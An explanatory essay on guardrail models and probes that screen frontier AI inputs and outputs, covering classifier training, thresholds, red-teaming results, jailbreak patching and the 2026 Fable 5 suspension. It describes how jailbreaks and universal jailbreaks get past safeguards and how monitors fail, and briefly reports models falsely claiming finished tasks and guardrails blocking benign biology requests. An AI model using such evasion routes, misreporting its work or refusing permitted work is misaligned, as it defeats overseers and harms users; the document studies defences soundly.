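# Guardrail models as a patching layer for frontier AI: monitoring inputs and outputs versus probing internal computations

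## What is a guardrail model, and why put one beside a frontier model?

A guardrail model is an AI model whose only job is to read text going into or coming out of another AI model and judge whether to allow it. Developers use guardrail models to keep people from misusing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for purposes such as making weapons or breaking into computer networks. A guardrail model is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and its whole output can be a single word, "safe" or "unsafe".

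Because the guardrail model is separate, its developer can change it without touching the frontier model. When someone finds a way past the safeguards, the developer retrains the small model and deploys the new version, much as a software company patches a security hole. Another way to monitor a frontier model is with a probe, a very small classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that reads the numbers the model computes internally. Probes cost far less to run than guardrail models, but each one works only with a particular model and can be used only by whoever controls the machines running it.

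### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "What does a high white blood cell count mean?" In a system with guardrail models on both inputs and outputs, the input guardrail first scores how likely the question is to be harmful. If the score is low, the question goes on to the frontier model.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("leukocyte" might become "leuk", "ocy" and "te"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The frontier model passes these lists through its layers, which are successive stages of calculation. A model with 80 layers rewrites each token's list 80 times, and the lists it produces along the way are its activations. The layers mix in information from the earlier text, so the activations for "cell" will differ depending on whether the words before it were "white blood" or "prison". The last layer produces one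 new token, which the model adds to the text before computing the next. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred such rounds.

The answer then goes to an output check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains why some products check both inputs and outputs. Blocking a bad request at the input saves the cost of running the main model, while the output check catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. An input check can run alongside the main model, but an output check may noticeably delay the answer if the system has to hold text back until the guardrail model has read it.

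The system delivers the answer unless something has raised an alarm. In that case, the simplest response is to refuse, with a stock sentence in place of the answer. The system can also hand the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. The blood-count question might well have been flagged, since Anthropic at first blocked almost everything to do with biology.

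A monitor, meaning any system that watches a model in use, can therefore work at two places on this path. It can check the text before or after the frontier model runs, or read the activations during the computation. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against misuse, likewise sorts guardrails by whether they act before, during or after the model runs. It also sorts them by the access they need. Anyone who can see the text can check it, including a company that rents a model over the internet. Reading activations requires white-box access, which is access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its internal calculations.

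Some deployed systems are more complex than the simple diagram. To detect hacking-related requests to Fable 5.1, a probe on the model's activations first screens all traffic, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Only the conversations it flags go to a separate language model. The system then combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block.

### Misses and false alarms

The people these checks are meant to stop look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write malware but comply once the user rewrites the request. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests, such as all questions about malware. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has found one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each step of a long project.

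Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 requests in a day, ten of them harmful. If it flags eight of the ten, its recall is 80 per cent. If it also flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless requests, its false positive rate is about 1 per cent, but more than nine in ten of its alarms are false because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. This is why developers of widely used products try to reduce the false positive rate by even fractions of a percentage point.

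Most monitors return a score, and the developer picks the decision threshold, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 in the example might catch a ninth harmful request and raise the false alarms from 100 to 300. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, and where to set it depends on which error does more harm. Artificial Analysis recommends leaning towards recall for child safety and clinical tools, and towards letting safe content through for social platforms and creative work.

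For the most serious risks, a developer may block some requests it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls these very probably benign requests a safety margin. A wide margin makes it harder to get a dangerous request through by making it look slightly more innocent, but it also means that students, nurses and researchers with harmless requests get answers from a weaker model.

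### Why training a model to refuse is not enough

Developers train frontier models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples of such requests paired with refusals and adjusting their weights until they usually refuse. The models keep most of the underlying knowledge, however, and refusal isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Wei and others that traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses: prompts unlike anything in the safety training, and conflicts between being safe and the other things the model has learned to do. More refusal training can reduce both weaknesses, but it can't cover every prompt someone might write.

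Refusal also does not improve steadily as models become more capable. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

A second layer helps because an attacker then has to defeat both. If refusal training failed on one attempt in 20, and the guardrail model independently missed one in 20, both would fail on one attempt in 400. In practice the failures are probably related, because a disguise that fools one language model may fool another, and attackers will look for prompts that fool both. The real gain is therefore probably smaller, and it depends on how differently the two layers work.

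Guardrail models can be jailbroken too. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is likely impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale. If some attacks will always get through, the developer needs to respond to each one quickly, and the clearest advantage of a separate layer is that it speeds up this response.

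A developer could instead change the frontier model itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the expense of retraining as one reason developers increasingly rely on external mechanisms. Retesting may account for more of that expense than computing power does. A developer can add refusals by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, without starting from scratch. But any change to the weights can alter behaviour unrelated to the patch, so the developer has reason to test the whole model again. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 covered seven areas, from hacking skill to honesty.

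Those tests suggest how much a model's behavior can change between versions. Mythos 5.1 followed instructions to assert minor falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did. It declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It was also less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Mythos 5.1 is a new model that Anthropic trained for many purposes at once, so we can't infer from this comparison how much a narrow round of refusal training would change other behavior. But it does show why a developer would hesitate to retrain a model every time someone reports a jailbreak.

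A guardrail model avoids that problem. Retraining it can make it flag too much or too little, but it cannot make the frontier model worse at mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained only its biology classifier and cut biology-related handovers by about 85 per cent in its own tests. A separate guardrail also lets a developer sell the same model to different customers with different restrictions. Anthropic offers one model to the general public as Fable 5.1 and to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.1. If it had built all the restrictions into the weights, it would have needed two models.

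However, a guardrail model adds delay and expense to every request it screens, including the great majority that are harmless, which is why Artificial Analysis call it "a tax on every request". By contrast, a developer pays for refusal training only once per model.

### From Llama Guard to standard practice

The first guardrails for chatbots came from social media. Companies already had tools for spotting abusive comments, such as Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, and applied them to chatbot conversations. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains why these tools were poorly suited to the job. They did not distinguish a user asking for something harmful from a model supplying it. Each enforced a fixed policy, and outsiders could not retrain them. They also used small models with limited language ability.

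A team at Meta built Llama Guard by training a general language model with seven billion weights on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, keeping the rest for testing. Llama Guard receives a conversation, a written list of forbidden categories, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the chatbot's. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories violated. Developers can use the probability it gives to that first word as a score and set a threshold.

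Inan and colleagues measured Llama Guard's performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier finds harmful items without flagging harmless ones across all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. On prompts from their own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945, against 0.764 for OpenAI's tool and 0.728 for Perspective. This test favoured Llama Guard, whose training data came from the same source and followed the same policy. On OpenAI's test data, Llama Guard scored 0.847, slightly below the OpenAI tool's 0.856. Real users' prompts are harder to classify than a developer's own examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of such prompts that none of the three tools had trained on, Llama Guard had the highest score, but it was only 0.626.

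When the team added a short description and two to four examples of each of OpenAI's categories to Llama Guard's instructions, its score on OpenAI's data rose to 0.872, ahead of OpenAI's tool. This is relevant to patching because the team adapted the guardrail model to a new policy by editing text, without further training. They also acknowledged that its safety training was all in English and that, as a language model, it might follow instructions hidden in the text it was judging.

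Others built on the design within a year. *WildGuard* (2024), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, added a third judgement, whether the chatbot had refused, and put more weight on prompts written to deceive. It matched or beat GPT-4, then one of the strongest general models, at the same work. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) came in several sizes and was trained mainly on synthetic examples, which a language model had written. Google reported that it scored 10.8 per cent higher than Llama Guard and 4.3 per cent higher than WildGuard on public benchmarks.

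These open models mostly cover the everyday harms of a consumer product, such as hate speech, sexual content and self-harm. Frontier developers have since applied the same idea to a narrower and more dangerous set of requests. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes five current practices for guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and against cyberattacks. Two change the model itself, by filtering dangerous material out of its training data and by training it further afterwards, including training it to refuse dangerous requests. Two more, monitoring and access control, apply once the model is in use. The fifth is testing before release, which helps developers choose the other safeguards. Guardrail models and probes are both forms of monitoring.

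*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitoring and intervention methods as "nearly ubiquitous among frontier AI systems", though with varying rigour. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 with refusal training, classifiers that monitor conversations in real time and penalties for offending accounts, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

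It is much harder for outsiders to learn how good these monitors are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, compares four companies' protections against biological misuse. It credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their safeguards were robust. Google DeepMind used classifiers too, but its report contained almost no information about them.

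## How does a classifier judge inputs and outputs?

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), which Anthropic published in January 2025, is one of the fullest accounts of a frontier developer's guardrail models. It describes two classifiers that guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a frontier model at the time, one for the user's inputs and one for the model's outputs. Anthropic has since replaced these classifiers, but it trained their successors in much the same way.

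### From written rules to training examples

The team started with a list of plain-English rules, which they call a constitution, setting out which topics to block and which to allow. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its blocked topics include acquiring, making and weaponising the chemicals most tightly controlled under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The list of allowed topics is much longer and includes soap-making, school laboratory work and gardening. It even includes making a fake ID and hacking into a power grid, because this classifier is meant to detect only content about chemical weapons.

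The team then turned the rules into training data using a version of Claude without refusal training, so that it would write harmful examples too. It wrote requests on the topics in both lists, along with answers, and another model removed any refusals. The team made variants of these examples by translating them, rewording them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Each variant keeps the label of the original, so the classifier has to learn to recognise a request for a nerve agent in Portuguese too. The team also added harmless requests collected from contractors.

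Including examples of permitted topics improved the detection of attacks by more than 40 per cent, even though these examples contain no attacks. A classifier that hasn't learned the difference between school chemistry and weapons chemistry will give both high scores. The developer then has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking school chemistry questions, so more attacks score below it.

The team got the best results by fine-tuning a model that had no safety training. Models already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because they had learned a broader idea of harm, in which any discussion of explosives might count as dangerous.

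### Scoring an answer token by token

The input classifier works much like Llama Guard, with the probability of a "harmful" verdict as its score.

The output classifier has a harder job because it has to judge an answer that the user is already reading. The team therefore gave it an extra layer that estimates, at every token, the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. As soon as this estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

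To train this classifier, the team needed a penalty for bad estimates. Take an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Write p(n) for the classifier's estimate after n tokens. The quantity that training tries to make small is:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + the sum, for n from 1 to T, of BCE(y, p(n))

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p(n) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p(n)) for a harmless one. If the classifier's estimate is 0.1 partway through an answer, the penalty is about 0.11 if the answer is harmless and about 2.3 if it is harmful. The next-token loss measures how well the classifier still predicts ordinary text. It helps the model keep its general language ability during training, and λ sets its weight.

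This formula treats every token separately, but in use the highest score matters most, because once the system stops an answer, it stays stopped even if later sentences would have been harmless. The team therefore wanted to train the classifier on its highest score so far. Doing so from the start made training unstable, since only one token in each answer then affected the result. They began with separate scores and gradually shifted to the running maximum over the first three quarters of training.

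Scoring at every token also makes false alarms more likely for long answers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk of a monitor like this as the probability that a safe answer sets it off at any step, and a long answer has more steps than a short one. If a developer picks a threshold using short answers, the monitor may cut off too many safe long ones.

Stopping an answer midway is only useful if the harmful part hasn't appeared yet. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7 per cent. They took the answers that the output classifier had blocked, cut each one at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, and asked a language model whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It was harmful in 117 cases, about 1.2 per cent of all the attempts.

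### The tests of 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, or asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The "over 3,000 hours" in their summary is the low end of that range.

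Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The team counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and none of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions, even across all their reports. One report seemed at first to have succeeded, but only because a fault in the surrounding software had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm.

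However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Stopping attackers is much easier when a system refuses that much ordinary traffic, so we can't tell from this test whether a usable system would stop them.

The team ran a sample of the test's prompts against several versions of the system to compare the layers of defence. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no refusal training, and about 14 per cent against one that had it. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5 per cent. The 16 per cent figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question so much that even an unguarded model gave little of value.

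To make the system more practical, the team built smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, expanded the list of permitted topics and recalibrated the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons. The team tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, which succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the classifiers and 4.4 per cent with them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper.

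The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. This difference, equal to 19 conversations, was not statistically significant. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Most of the added cost came from reading inputs, which averaged about 19,300 tokens in the sampled traffic, compared with about 600 for the answers.

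In some settings, the classifiers would wrongly flag more requests than the 0.38-point figure suggests. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons topics, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74 per cent. Chemists would also have run into false positives far more often than most users. The chemical-weapons version wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26 per cent of those in GPQA, which are much more advanced. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones.

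In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Even so, the result shows that a few thousand hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak are only weak evidence that a system is secure.

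### Reading the question and the answer together

An output-only classifier must judge answers without seeing the questions, and some answers make no sense that way. For example, "Yes, but let it cool first" could be advice about a cake or about something dangerous. An input-only classifier must predict from the request what the model will write. Sharma and colleagues tried to address these limitations by training their input classifier to block requests for answers in code, but attackers still found ways to exploit them.

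In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it. It first scores the user's prompt. As the model writes, it then scores each new batch of tokens along with everything before it. The team's existing input classifier worked well for this, so they didn't need to train a new model.

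In red-teaming, the older pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate. The team counted a failure as serious if one attack got harmful answers to more than five of eight questions. The difference could be due to chance. If the exchange classifier were as weak as the older pair, we would expect about four failures in 226,000 queries, and would see two or fewer about a fifth of the time. Attackers also took longer to beat the exchange classifier. They found one universal jailbreak against it, after 100 hours, and four against the older pair, after 27 hours on average.

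The exchange classifier used about 50 per cent more compute than the pair, mainly because it used a larger model to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute needed by adding less demanding monitors in front of it.

### Guardrail models that read the policy

All of these classifiers learn their rules from examples. To permit a topic it used to block, Anthropic has to change the constitution, generate new examples and retrain. Another kind of guardrail model takes the rules as input each time it judges something.

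OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models of this kind, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. The developer gives the model a written policy and the text to judge, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. If a gaming forum forbids posts about cheating, but its moderators decide that discussing old, fixed exploits is harmless, they can add a sentence saying so to the policy, and the model will judge the next post under the new rule.

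The distinction between the two kinds isn't sharp, since Meta's team had already adapted Llama Guard to OpenAI's categories through its instructions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did the same with Llama Guard 4, replacing its categories with those of the social network Bluesky. The paper also tested Shieldstral, a small model built to work with changing policies. This flexibility took more computation, because the model was run ten times on every post, once for each type of harm.

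OpenAI uses a similar internal model, Safety Reasoner, and says it can update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new product with a strict policy, then relaxes the policy as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16 per cent of all the computing power. For subjects such as biology, OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant conversations and sends only those to Safety Reasoner.

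A classifier that reads the policy can still misapply it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once and had to get every verdict right. The larger model succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the much bigger GPT-5 but less often than Safety Reasoner, which succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

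Models apply longer policies less accurately. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule that a conversation broke, using policies written for particular applications. When the policies had about 16 independent rules, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got the list exactly right in 38.6 per cent of cases. When the policies also had exceptions and conditions, as most real ones do, its score fell to 2.0 per cent, while GPT-5.5, a frontier model, fell from 54.0 to 35.3 per cent. This is a stricter test than most guardrails face, because a model that spots five broken rules out of six would fail it but still block the conversation. Much of the difficulty lay in combining the rules. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard's score on the harder policies rose to 42.3 per cent.

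A guardrail model can reach the right verdict while largely ignoring the policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply custom policies, switched to "safe" in only 36 per cent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size, switched in 64 per cent, and in 82 per cent when it reasoned first. Changing only the order of the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82 to 74 per cent. DynaGuard probably relies more on what it learned in training about how harmful text usually looks than on the policy. One possible remedy, described in *SingGuard* (2026), is to train a model on the same text under different rules, with a different correct label each time.

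The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, so we don't know how it would have performed. But a developer who edits a policy should check that the verdicts have changed, just as they would test a retrained classifier. Policy-reading models are most attractive where rules change often and mistakes do little harm. For a narrow and very dangerous subject such as nerve agents, where the rules seldom change, a trained classifier seems better.

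### Where to set the threshold

Both kinds of guardrail model can produce a score, so both need a threshold. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95 per cent, so it catches 95 of the harmful requests. Its false positive rate is 0.05 per cent, so it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, and fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct.

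The classifier is reasonably good; the problem is that only one in 100,000 requests here is harmful. This share is called the base rate, and ignoring it is known as the base-rate fallacy. To guard against this mistake, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well monitors predict unethical actions by AI models, calculates how often an alarm would be right if 8 per cent of cases were harmful. At that base rate, more than 99 per cent of our classifier's flags would be correct. A claim that a monitor's alarms are usually right therefore means very little unless we know how common the harmful cases were.

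The table shows what happens in the example when the developer moves the threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of the same width. Real scores are messier, but the pattern is similar.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| As in the example | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
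| High | 85 | 500 | 15% |
| Very high | 75 | 100 | 43% |

Moving from the example's threshold to the lowest one catches four more harmful requests and flags 45,000 more harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to flagged requests and how serious the harm is. If a person had to spend five minutes on each of the example's 5,000 false alarms, the reviews would take more than 400 hours of work a day. If the system instead hands flagged requests to a weaker model, only one harmless request in 2,000 gets a worse answer. Wrongly blocking 45,000 more requests might be justified to catch four requests for help with a pandemic virus, but not to catch four insults, which is why Anthropic accepted a wide safety margin for biology in Fable 5.

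Real attackers would make the figures worse because they word harmful requests to score low. Recall on plainly worded requests will therefore overstate how many attacks the classifier catches. False positive rates this low are also hard to measure, because our classifier would flag only two or three conversations in a sample of 5,000 harmless ones, like the sample Anthropic used in 2025.

To choose their thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms for three collections of prompts, including one of harmless requests that look harmful. They then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

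Strict limits like these can change which guardrail model is best. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared safety classifiers that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer at once. Reasoning improved overall accuracy. But when the researchers set the threshold so that a fine-tuned classifier flagged at most 1 per cent of harmless texts, it caught 40.0 per cent of harmful texts without reasoning and only 13.8 per cent with it. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when they were wrong. In one case, the estimated probability that a safe request was unsafe rose from 9 to 99 per cent as the model reasoned, too high for any reasonable threshold to separate the request from a real attack.

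Reasoning may not even improve average accuracy. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a reasoning guardrail and a much smaller classifier on the same data, and found that reasoning did not make the verdicts more accurate. The small classifier needed about a hundredth of the computation. Na adds that current tests may be too easy to show the benefits of reasoning. Reasoning does seem useful for custom policies, since it helped Qwen3-4B follow the edited rules in Li and colleagues' test. When the rules are fixed and the false positive rate must be very low, a classifier that answers without reasoning looks like the better first check.

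## How is a vulnerability patched without touching the frontier model?

When a developer learns of an attack that its classifiers miss, it can patch the classifiers without changing the frontier model's weights.

### The patch cycle

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a chatbot to help with malware despite its classifiers. The developer can't patch this weakness until it learns of the prompt. The researcher may report it, perhaps through a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, or the developer may find the conversation in its own records. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 users for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that this policy harms its relations with customers.

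Reporting a jailbreak doesn't always lead to a patch. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Although he leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release, he finds that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

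The developer next tries to reproduce the attack to find out whether the jailbreak is real and which layer of defence failed. Shortly after the launch of Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what he called a successful jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also said that he had only bypassed the model's own refusals and that the classifiers, which run separately, had kept working, in which case they needed no patch.

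If the attack is real, the developer rates its severity to decide how quickly to respond. The developer then generates variants of the attack, because a classifier trained on a single prompt might learn only that prompt's wording. After retraining the classifier on the variants and harmless text, the developer checks that it stops the attack without flagging too many harmless requests.

Finally, the developer installs the new classifier on its servers. Users don't have to update anything, since their next request passes through the new version. But someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it without any classifier. A developer can update a probe the same way, although retraining it is more complicated because the probe depends on one particular model.

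Releasing a new frontier model is not a substitute for patching. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor still worked unchanged.

### Virtual patching in web security

Companies that run websites have long used a similar method, called virtual patching. Suppose an online shop's software has a flaw that lets anyone read the customer database by typing a certain kind of text into the search box. Fixing the flaw could take weeks, especially if another company wrote the software. Until then, the shop can block the known exploit with a web application firewall, a filter in front of the site that rejects requests containing that kind of text.

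In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging component used in a vast number of programs. Many companies didn't know which of their systems contained it, so they set up filters to block attacks while they searched. Attackers soon reworded their requests to get past the first filters, so the companies had to keep extending the filters.

A retrained guardrail model has the same speed advantage as a firewall rule and the same weakness against rewording. An engineer can read a firewall rule and predict what it will block, but nobody writes out a guardrail model's rules as patterns. The model may also block attack variants and harmless requests that nobody anticipated.

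A virtual patch is also meant to be temporary. Once programmers have corrected the shop's software, the shop no longer needs the filter. A frontier model usually can't be corrected in the same way, because largely the same knowledge helps an attacker attack a program and helps its owner repair it. The developer therefore has to keep the filter for as long as it offers the model.

### How many examples does a patch need?

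Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences of the time within hours of their release, so Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers put more effort into noticing new jailbreaks and responding quickly, instead of hoping to build a defence that never fails. They tested whether a guardrail model could learn to block a whole family of jailbreaks from a handful of examples.

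They applied each of six published jailbreaking strategies to 100 harmful requests, as examples a developer might observe. They made a second set with the same strategies for testing. A third set used altered versions of the strategies, which the defence had not seen before the test, to represent attackers who adapt. Llama Guard 2, a successor to Meta's original guardrail model, screened the inputs to three chat models, including GPT-4o.

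The team then gave a language model one successful example of each strategy and had it write 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at other harmful requests. They compared five ways of using these imitations, and the best was to fine-tune Llama Guard 2 on them, mixed with harmless prompts from real users. Averaged across the chat models, this cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6 per cent and that of the altered versions by 93.6 per cent. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about once in 500 attempts in its original form, and about once in 30 in an altered form.

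When the team trained the guardrail only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks of both kinds combined succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.3 per cent with 1,000 imitations per strategy. The quality of the model that wrote the imitations had a smaller effect. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the success rate by about 40 per cent.

One of the other four methods closely resembled a firewall rule. A language model wrote text patterns to match the attacks, and the system rejected any prompt that matched. Given one example per attack strategy, this method cut the success rate of the original attacks more than fifteenfold, but it did much worse than the fine-tuned guardrail against altered versions of them. This is good evidence that a learned classifier makes a better patch than a fixed pattern.

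The fine-tuned guardrail refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, perhaps partly because Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on the collection of user prompts used both for fine-tuning and for measuring refusals. Some of the improvement would then come from the guardrail adapting to this kind of text. A developer whose classifier is already well fitted to its users' traffic may have to accept more false positives.

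In the experiment, Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer would recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, and they did not try to find new weaknesses in the patched guardrail. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the system adapts might design attacks around it, and that rapid response works best when each failure does little harm. It could interrupt a hacking campaign that needs weeks of help from a model, but it would come too late if a single answer were enough to cause a disaster.

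### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-known patch to a guardrail model followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, so a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given anyone those abilities.

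Within days, researchers at Amazon reported that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the report, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

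Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the step unprecedented. The Commerce Department cited, among other grounds, the risk that the models would be used for military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but they knew of no precedent for using such a concern to restrict every foreign person worldwide.

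Officials explained the export controls mostly through the press and in Congress. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic for not taking requests to fix the problem seriously enough. The outlet also reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". An official who believed that the public had access to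 Mythos-level abilities and that the developer was in no hurry to act would have had good reason not to wait for a patch.

Anthropic disputed both beliefs. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release a model.

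Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, went further and denied that there had been any bypass. Anthropic had privately shown her the researchers' paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she wrote that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests. The researchers had the model repair faulty code and, after several manual steps, obtained scripts that tested the repairs, which is work defenders do every day. She concluded that removing this ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs, and that attackers would have similarly capable foreign and open-weight models within months anyway.

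Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support shows how much they valued the model for defence, but it is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

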